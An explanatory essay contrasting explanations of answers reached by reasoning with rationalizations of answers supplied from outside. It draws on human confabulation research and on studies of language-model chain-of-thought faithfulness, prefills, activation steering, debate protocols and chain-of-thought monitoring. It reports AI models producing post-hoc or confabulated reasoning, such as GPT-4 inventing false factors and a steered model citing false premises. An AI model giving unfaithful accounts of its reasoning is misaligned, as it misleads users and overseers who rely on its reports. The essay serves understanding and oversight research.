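# Rationalizing an answer you were handed versus explaining one you reached

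## What separates a handed answer from a reached one

A person can explain an answer they reached by working on a question, or they can look for reasons to support an answer someone else supplied, as a lawyer does for a client or a pupil does when assigned one side of a classroom debate. Language models can do both. These are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An explanation of a reached answer and a case for a supplied one may look the same on the page. People disagree about whether they differ in how they are produced and what they reveal, and about how far a reader should trust either.

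A handed answer is a conclusion that comes from outside, before the explainer has given any reasons, while a reached answer is one the explainer arrived at by processing the question. To rationalize is to give reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not produce. Being handed an answer makes rationalization more likely, but explainers can also rationalize answers they reached themselves.

### Three texts about 391

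A prime number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. To find out whether 391 is prime, it is enough to try dividing it by every prime up to 19. If two numbers multiply to 391, at least one must be below 20, because 20 × 20 is 400.

Someone who tests 391 for divisibility by each prime in turn finds that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it but 17 does, since 17 × 23 = 391. The number is therefore not prime, and the solver explains the answer by describing the search. An advocate told to argue that 391 is prime can truthfully report that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it, and stop there. Another advocate, told to argue that it is not prime, can write down 17 × 23 = 391, which is a proof regardless of who chose the conclusion.

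None of these texts contains a false step. The case for "prime" is incomplete because it leaves out 17 and 19, and its conclusion seems to hold only because it omits 17, which divides 391. The case for "not prime" is true and complete, and it may match the solver's text word for word. It differs only in whether it reflects the writer's actual reason. The solver says "not prime" because of the factors, while the advocate says it because of the instruction and would have argued "prime" if told to. The advocate's text is correct about 391, but it would be false as a reply to "what made you conclude this?"

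The steps a model gives to support an answer can also be false when nobody supplied that answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it was not and gave the factors 13 × 745, which multiply to 9685. Asked separately, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. Across three sets of questions, it rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when the researchers presented them alone in a new session.

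AI researchers have standard terms for part of this distinction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. The case for "prime" is plausible to anyone who has forgotten the rule about 19. Faithfulness is much harder to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

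An explanation can also leave things out without being unfaithful. A solver who writes only "17 × 23" and skips the six failed trials has given a full proof and misreported nothing, even though the record of the search is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this point about language models, whose internal computation is spread over so many parts that any short account in words must omit some of it.

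### Where the answer came from, and when it settled

Handed and reached answers differ in whether the answer came from outside or from the explainer. People often confuse this with a difference in timing, which is whether the answer was settled before the writing began or during it.

Timing matters for language models because many write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text before the final answer. The steps may not produce the answer, even though they appear first. Reasoning that follows a settled answer is post-hoc reasoning, whether the model was handed the answer or reached it. Origin and timing vary independently, so there are four cases.

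| | Answer settled before the reasoning | Answer settled during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **From outside** | An advocate receives "prime" and looks for support | A hint tilts the weighing of the evidence until the hinted answer wins |
| **From the explainer** | GPT-4 rejects 9677 as a prime, then writes false factors | The solver tries 17 and finds 23 |

It is easy to make a model reason post hoc about an answer it has reached. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. Post-hoc reasoning also happens where a reader can't see it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). They applied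 the probe at the last position before the chain of thought began to predict the model's eventual answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped accuracy most. This is what one would expect if easy answers settle early and hard ones form during the writing.

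Much larger models trained to reason at length show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations. On questions that mainly call for recall, this worked almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on, though the gap between probe and text remained larger for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

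A single text can also change from derivation to post-hoc reasoning partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off after each sentence and forced the model to answer. Typically, the model went from having no firm answer to its final one in a single sentence. That sentence came after only 13 to 23% of the text for one Google model, and after 43 to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often hedged and rechecked but had almost no effect on the answer. To test this another way, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the turning point, and in 61% when they came before it. The researchers had kept only problems on which the chain of thought clearly raised the model's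 confidence, so the early steps did contribute to the answer in these cases.

The remaining case, in which the answer comes from outside but is not settled in advance, is the hardest to picture. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as "a subtle bias that accumulates mostly silently" during the reasoning. If so, the model weighs the evidence a little differently at each step until it reaches the hinted answer, rather than adopting that answer first and then defending it. Whether this counts as rationalization depends partly on the definition, because the hint helped produce the written reasons, but those reasons also helped produce the answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) concludes that a chain of thought can misdescribe how a model reasoned even when it causally affects the model's answer.

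### Ways of handing a model an answer

An experimenter or a user can supply an answer more or less openly. In rough order from open to hidden:

- An instruction names the answer and asks for an argument. In a close variant, the model receives a question with its answer and has to write reasoning that connects them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, examine this practice, which turns collections of questions and answers into training material.
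- A user's suggestion mentions an answer without requiring the model to agree. Zaman and Srivastava's version credits the suggestion to a Stanford professor.
- A pattern in the examples points to the answer. A prompt may open with solved questions in which the correct option is always the same letter, or in which black squares mark it, and the square then turns up beside one option of the new question.
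- A prefill is text that someone else inserts into the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use three forms: invented private reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, the opening words of a reply, and a complete earlier reply in which the model appears to have taken a side already.
- A change to internal activations puts no words in the prompt at all. Cox and colleagues took the direction in activation space that separates "yes" answers from "no" answers and added it to the activations while the model wrote.

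The cues in the middle of the list push a model toward an answer for reasons unrelated to the question. They create what researchers call a biased context, and many experiments on whether models report such influences depend on them. Prefilling began as an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support it, according to the release notes on Anthropic's *Claude Platform*.

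In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, editing a model's activations flipped its verdict on a sentence about sport to "plausible", and the model justified this in its chain of thought with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They call this confabulation, meaning the invention of false premises to support an answer, though psychologists use the word for a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, which is also the fault in the argument that 391 is prime. The edit stayed active while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected the answer directly as well as the reasoning.

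### The contrast in symbols

Peng and colleagues write the difference as reasoning drawn from P(R | Q) against reasoning drawn from P(R | Q, A). Q is the question and A is the answer. R is the reasoning text, a sequence of words r₁, r₂, and so on. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". So P(R | Q) says how likely the model is to write each possible piece of reasoning when it has only the question, and P(R | Q, A) says how likely each is when the answer is in view as well. Because a model writes one word at a time, the answer can influence every word:

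P(R | Q, A) = P(r₁ | Q, A) × P(r₂ | Q, A, r₁) × P(r₃ | Q, A, r₁, r₂) × …

A competent solver asked whether 391 is prime would seldom write a solution that tries the primes up to 13 and stops, missing the factor 17. If the solver has already been told that the answer is "prime", that solution becomes one of the most likely things to write.

Seeing the answer need not distort anything. Suppose that A did no more than select, from all the reasoning the model might have written anyway, the pieces that end in A. Bayes' rule would then give

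P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

If the model nearly always reaches A unaided, P(A | Q) is close to 1 and the two distributions are almost the same, so handing it the answer would hardly change the reasoning. If the model would rarely reach A, the formula selects its rare mistakes, and the advocate's text reads like the work of a careless solver. But a model with A in its prompt may not follow the formula, and may produce reasoning it would never have written from Q alone. Peng and colleagues use the term anchoring for the measured dependence of a reasoning text on a visible answer. They worry that a model that learns from reasoning written with A in view will later have to reason without it.

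The notation shows whether A is in the context, but not who put it there. Once GPT-4 had written that 9677 is not prime, that statement was in its context, so it generated the false factors from P(R | Q, A) even though the answer was its own. The notation also omits an answer that a model has settled on in its activations but not yet written, as in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

### What the audience knows

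The effect of an argument also depends on whether its audience knows that someone supplied the answer. Suppose a solver gets nine such questions in ten right, whichever answer is correct, and a reader starts at 50% for "prime". Hearing the solver say "prime" should take the reader to 90%. Hearing it from an advocate whose side was decided by a coin toss should leave the reader at 50%, because only the content of the argument can then be evidence. A reader who mistakes the advocate for a solver would therefore be 40 points too confident on the bare assertion alone. Knowing about the assignment also changes how a reader should treat an omission. A solver who stops testing divisors at 13 seems careless, but when a known advocate for "prime" stops there, the reader has a good reason to try 17. The factors 17 × 23 prove that the number is not prime, whether or not the reader knows about the assignment.

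Research on AI oversight has turned this situation into formal protocols, in which a judge, either a person or a weaker model, hears the arguments and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such protocol, called debate. Two AIs state their answers, then take turns making short statements, each trying to win the judge's verdict. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The example of 391 shows why that might hold. The debater for "prime" lists six numbers that don't divide 391, the opponent replies "17 × 23", and the judge needs only one multiplication to settle the matter.

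In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge may ask questions but has to think of 17 unaided. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the correct answer exactly half the time, so that the judge could not infer anything from which side the consultant argued. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, since the user usually has one model's answer to accept or reject. Unlike the judge, though, the user can't assume that the answer has a 50% chance of being correct.

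In Irving and colleagues' original game, the AIs choose their own answers, but later experiments mostly assign them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of protocol in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Assigned-role protocols hand the AI an answer to defend, while in open-role protocols the consultant or one of the two debaters defends the answer it would choose itself. An open role lets the AI argue for an answer it reached, though it may still have settled on that answer before it started writing the argument.

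There are three views on how much the difference between a handed answer and a reached one should matter to someone deciding what to trust. One is that people construct their reasons afterwards in both cases, so an explanation of a reached answer is no better a guide to its causes than an argument written for an assigned conclusion. Another is that reasoning that produced an answer can explain it in a way that reasoning made to fit the answer cannot. The third is that an argument should be judged apart from its source, just as anyone can check that 17 × 23 = 391 without knowing where the factors came from.

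## The view that people construct their reasons afterwards in both cases

According to the first view, someone explaining their own answer does much the same thing as an advocate arguing for a client. Both start from the conclusion and look for reasons that would make sense of it, but only the advocate is aware of doing so. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists knew what had swayed people, or which option they had actually picked, and could compare that with the reasons people gave.

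### Reasons an outsider could have given

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance.

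In another study, the psychologists introduced the influence themselves. They had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. When the psychologists asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

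Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a response by asking themselves what would normally cause it and settling on something plausible, rather than by consulting a record of how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies hadn't come.

If so, an outsider who knows the situation but can't see into the person's mind should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether it described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities, then reported how each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group, who never saw the file, answered general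 questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
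| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The outsiders' guesses closely matched the readers' reports on every quality. The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, and the outsiders were just as accurate there (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They report no such comparison for the stockings, but for the word pairs, outsiders' guesses again resembled the students' reports, and neither matched the real effects.

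Critics have pointed out that many of the students may have been right about why they named Tide. If 10% give the expected word without the cue and 20% give it with the cue, about half of those who gave it with the cue would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the hidden influences they studied might often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so the causes people named could have mattered more.

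Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, judged that the stockings study fails at least one of their criteria for testing awareness. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people may have been "shopping around", passing over the garments they saw first in favour of later ones. If so, their choices depended on the order in which they looked, and those who denied that the position on the table had influenced them were nearly right.

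*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data don't hold up once demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest how participants ought to respond, are considered. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might deny a silly-sounding influence to avoid looking foolish. The same article calls the comparison with outsiders confounded. Outsiders may have learned from their own experience what sways them, so agreement between participants and outsiders can't show that neither group relies on introspection. The job-applicant study also compared group averages, which can't show whether a particular reader knew that the spilled coffee had swayed her more than most. A later reanalysis of its data found evidence that readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

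Timing also matters, because the psychologists asked their questions after the event, though often within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might give more accurate reports if someone interrupted them during a decision or coached them in introspection. Researchers who ask people to think aloud while solving a problem avoid the delay.

### Explanations from a divided brain

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of where the eyes are looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left half. A picture shown briefly on the left therefore reaches the right half, and the patient typically can't say what it showed.

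In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement to test a patient called P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half at the same time, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which suits the snow. When they asked him why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had information about the claw and where both hands were pointing, but none about the snow.

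Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a system that constructs a coherent explanation of whatever the person does, including actions that began elsewhere in the brain. In his view, the interpreter works in everyone, and split-brain surgery only makes its mistakes easier to see.

But the first part of P.S.'s answer was true. He did point to the chicken because of the claw, and he said so just before giving the false story about the shed. His answer is good evidence that true and false explanations can sound alike, but weaker evidence that both were guesses, because the speaking half of his brain had access to the real cause of only one choice.

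Researchers have also questioned how completely the operation divides a person. In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could use speech or either hand to indicate whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from movements that the other half starts. The dispute is mainly about whether the patients have one mind or two, and P.S.'s story about the shed is false either way. But the patients studied are a few people with long histories of epilepsy, so conclusions about everyone else need other evidence.

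### Swapping the answer

The psychologists in the studies above had to establish the real cause of a response before they could call an explanation false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had rejected.

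The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because of flawed handling, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Counting every later sign of detection, including swaps people picked out after the researchers explained the trick, they noticed no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more, but they still caught no more than 27% at the time, even when the faces looked quite different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

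The researchers then compared the reasons for swapped choices with the reasons for real ones, using raters who didn't know which were which. The two sets did not differ in length, tense, laughter, emotion, detail or certainty, or in how often people had no reason to offer. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those reports. Some reasons for swapped choices were plainly false because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde.

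The experiment by Johansson and colleagues is the cleanest human test of this view, because participants were handed an answer and took it for one they had reached. People assigned a position to defend know it was assigned, and may argue differently for that reason alone. These participants didn't know, so any difference between their explanations of handed and reached answers should come from having really made the choice. Johansson and colleagues found almost no difference, and they mention a radical reading on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting is what "needs to be argued for". Researchers have since tried something similar on language models, using prefills.

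However, this comparison is a weaker test than it sounds. The explanations averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she has nice eyes and a lovely smile", so they had little room to differ. Identical words can also have different causes, as with the solver's and the advocate's proofs that 391 is not prime.

### From faces to jam, morals and politics

The same researchers, at Lund University in Sweden, repeated the faces experiment in 2006 with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues took the method to a supermarket. They had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and asked them to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half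 even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People can also miss swaps when the swapped items are opinions rather than jams. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey on moral questions. As people turned the page, a patch of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of some statements, so that a mark of agreement now stood beside the opposite claim. The researchers then asked them to explain their ratings. People missed most of the reversals, 69% missed at least one of the two, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer. In a study published in 2013, the group altered people's replies to a political survey during a Swedish general election so that the totals put each person in the opposing camp. People detected no more than 22% of the altered replies, and 92% accepted the false overall score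 as their own.

The 69% figure is a percentage of people, which makes the effect sound larger than a rate per reversal would. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 72% of participants missed at least one of three altered questionnaire answers, but participants corrected 61% of the alterations overall.

By 2014 other laboratories had found the effect too. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe it as replicated across a variety of domains and note that people sometimes come to like the swapped option more. But detection rates vary widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time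 and more than half afterwards, whereas younger children choosing between toys noticed about half immediately. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people noticed 18.9% of 238 swaps immediately and 60.9% in all.

### Noticing without saying so

Such gaps suggest that some people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Before the researchers revealed the swaps, 30 of the 41 mentioned them when asked generally whether anything had seemed special. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, people correctly picked out 84% of the swaps, including about five in six of those they had not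 objected to at the time, and rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped.

Ten people never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the task, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. These people knew the answer wasn't theirs, so they were more like advocates assigned a side than people sincerely misreporting their own minds. The similarity between their reasons and genuine ones would therefore reveal little about self-knowledge.

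Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people objected. This supports the idea of silent detection, although pupils might also respond to a mismatch the person isn't aware of.

The results for faces were less damaging to the original finding. In a second experiment, 23 people shown black-and-white portraits objected to 60% of the swaps but could later identify only 20 of the 68 they had clearly let pass. Grassi and colleagues attribute this partly to how forgettable unfamiliar faces are. They acknowledge that their identification task is also imperfect, because people who have just learned about the trick may work out which pictures were wrong instead of remembering that they noticed. In a thesis at Lund, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it, which politeness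 or confusion about the task can't easily explain. Silent detection probably explains many apparent cases of choice blindness, especially on computers and with memorable pictures, but not all.

### What guided recall brings back

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether people could learn to notice more about how they make decisions. They repeated the faces experiment with 30 students, giving each the wrong photograph three times. For two of these swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the third, the student turned the photograph over only after an interview that could last 45 minutes. The interviewer guided the student back to the moment of choosing, asking what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew that they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question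 tends to prompt justifications.

Students detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it. Their ordinary explanations mostly listed features of the face, while the guided ones described a process, such as imagining how the woman would react to a greeting.

The experiment gives good reason to think that people remember more about a choice than they report when quickly asked why they made it. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong, though Petitmengin and colleagues checked that no question hinted at the face. The interview also let students rehearse their memory for many minutes before they saw any misleading evidence, whereas the usual procedure shows them the wrong face from the start. Students in the interview condition detected only about a third of the swaps as soon as they turned the photograph over. Their other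 detections came later, around the time the experimenter revealed the trick.

Remembering which face one chose is also different from knowing why one chose it. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to the process by which what they saw, felt and intended leads to a choice, not that they have private knowledge of those things. A student may recall looking at a woman's mouth and then choosing her, but that doesn't establish that the mouth was the reason for the choice. Noticing the swap shows that the student remembered the face well, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the student's reasons.

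### How much the view can claim

The view is about where explanations come from, and it is compatible with many of them being correct. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who dislikes a stranger because the stranger walked up and hit them. The victim will name the right cause, and so would any bystander. A person can therefore construct a reason afterwards and still be right, just as an advocate assigned to argue that 391 is not prime can be right.

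The experiments are good evidence that people can give fluent, confident reasons without access to what moved them, and that listeners may not be able to tell. They don't show that people always work this way. People who miss a swap remember their choice too weakly, or trust the experimenter too much, to reject false evidence about it. They might still draw on that memory when nobody has tampered with the evidence. Most of these choices were also quick matters of taste with no steps to remember, unlike a search for the factors of 391.

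Even in the original faces experiment, some explanations seem to have come from the real choice. Some people who had not noticed that they were holding the wrong picture gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues put these reasons in a separate category and count them as unquestionably truthful.

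## The view that reasoning which produces an answer can explain it

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has steps to report, because they have to find 7 × 45 = 315 and remember it before they can reach 765, whereas someone choosing between two faces may have none. According to the second view, such steps produce the answer, so an explanation that reports them describes part of what caused it. An answer someone was handed has no such steps behind it, and an advocate defending it could give quite different reasons for the same conclusion.

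### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of when people can report their own thinking. Whatever a person is attending to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items. Some of it passes into long-term memory and the rest disappears. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has the 7, a carried 3, the 315 and finally the 765 in short-term memory at different moments, and can say each one aloud as it comes up. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate step to report. Practice can also make harder tasks automatic, so that their intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory and can't be reported.

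The theory implies several conditions for a reliable report. People should speak while they work or immediately afterwards, since later they have to search long-term memory and may fill the gaps by guessing. They should say what they are thinking without explaining it, because explaining makes them attend to information they otherwise wouldn't. The experimenter should also avoid suggesting the answer, because a solver who says "yes" when asked about a particular subgoal may be guessing. An unprompted mention of that subgoal is stronger evidence that it played a part.

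Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend that people warm up by thinking aloud while solving problems such as 24 × 36. People who do this properly say fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". People who must explain their thinking to a listener are more coherent, but they also tend to switch to more orderly methods that are easier to describe, and they usually perform better. Asking for an explanation can therefore change the thinking it was meant to reveal.

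In Ericsson and Simon's view, the studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on did not meet these conditions. In most, the questions came too long after the task, and in many, people could answer them without consulting their memories. Some people were asked why they had behaved differently from participants in another group, a comparison they had never made during the task. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, at least about problems that people solve in steps.

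Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory on 24 students, who solved four kinds of problem either silently or while thinking aloud. Talking lowered their accuracy at adding three three-digit numbers by 14 percentage points. The theory can account for this drop, because such sums already fill short-term memory. But talking also raised their accuracy at picking the better of two gambles by 20 points, which the theory does not predict. Comparison with what people said while working showed that students forgot or invented a good deal on all four tasks when they solved a problem silently and reported their thoughts straight afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) likewise found that people revealed more of their decision-making when they spoke during the task than afterwards.

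Thinking aloud is therefore the better record, although it can alter the thinking it records and leaves some of it out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

### Why a model may have to write its steps down

Several works compare a model's chain of thought with human thinking out loud. One of them, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. A model's structure can make this unavoidable. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers. To produce each word or piece of a word, a transformer passes information up the stack once. Later positions in the text can use what a layer has computed, but only in the layers above it. A result from the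 top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down, because the written word enters at the bottom when the model produces the next one.

Suppose the task is to square 5, keep the remainder after dividing by 391, and repeat with each result until the model has squared four times. The results are 25, 234, 16 and 256, and each depends on the one before. If the model's layers can do only two squarings in one pass, it can get from 5 to 234, but then it has to write 234 and read it back to reach 256. If someone changes the 234 to 233 before the model reads it, the same procedure gives 81.

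A model that already has 256 in its prompt doesn't need these steps to get the answer. It could still write out the correct sequence, or invent one that ends in 256, and changing the 234 might not affect its answer. Its text could be identical to the text of a model that calculated the answer, even though the 234 is a cause of the answer only when the model calculates it. An experimenter can test for this difference without relying on the model's account of itself.

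*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can perform one after another. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. The claim that some of these computations are impossible without the steps rests partly on unproved conjectures about computation. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds more on sequential problems.

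Li and colleagues also trained transformers on repeated squaring and on modular addition, which means adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder. A network can add many pairs of numbers at once, so shallow transformers can do modular addition without written steps. On repeated squaring, fairly shallow transformers succeeded with written steps, but without those steps transformers either needed great depth or failed. A model might show a running total for the addition that looks just like the list of squares, but it could have found the sum without writing that total.

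Many ordinary questions are like the addition in this respect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models without a built-in reasoning phase scored 68 to 95% on two sets of exam and school-science questions while writing at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction between chain of thought as computation, which the model uses to reach its answer, and chain of thought as rationalization, which it produces afterwards. Researchers often overlook the distinction. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting models.

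Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base an AI safety proposal on the same idea in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that people should monitor models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, which might appear for two reasons. A model may need to write its reasoning down to complete a hard task, or it may merely tend to do so. They consider the tendency less robust, because a model could lose it through training or override it. The need is more reliable, but it exists only for tasks that are hard enough, and even then it guarantees only that the text contains something the model uses. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human language.

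### Cutting, altering and replacing the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had earlier tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. Most of their experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, typically after writing three to six sentences of reasoning, and the researchers altered that reasoning in four ways.

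The researchers first cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an answer. They also replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%.

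In the table, 0 means that interfering never changed the answer. Higher numbers mean that it changed the answer more often, averaged over the points where the researchers interfered.

| Questions | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
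| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The algebra and science results fit the argument from necessity. The model did much better at algebra with written steps, which changed its answer more than 60% of the time, and it hardly needed them on easy science questions. The logic results fit less well. There the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can evidently depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it.

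The other two interventions tested whether the reasoning improved accuracy through something besides its stated content. If the model had only needed more processing time, replacing the reasoning with a string of dots should have improved accuracy, but it didn't. If the wording had carried hidden information, rewording the text should have lowered accuracy. But when Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same for almost all the question sets.

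They then compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing steps, so dependence on the reasoning did not always rise as models shrank. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. The argument from necessity predicts this, since a more capable model can do more without writing anything down.
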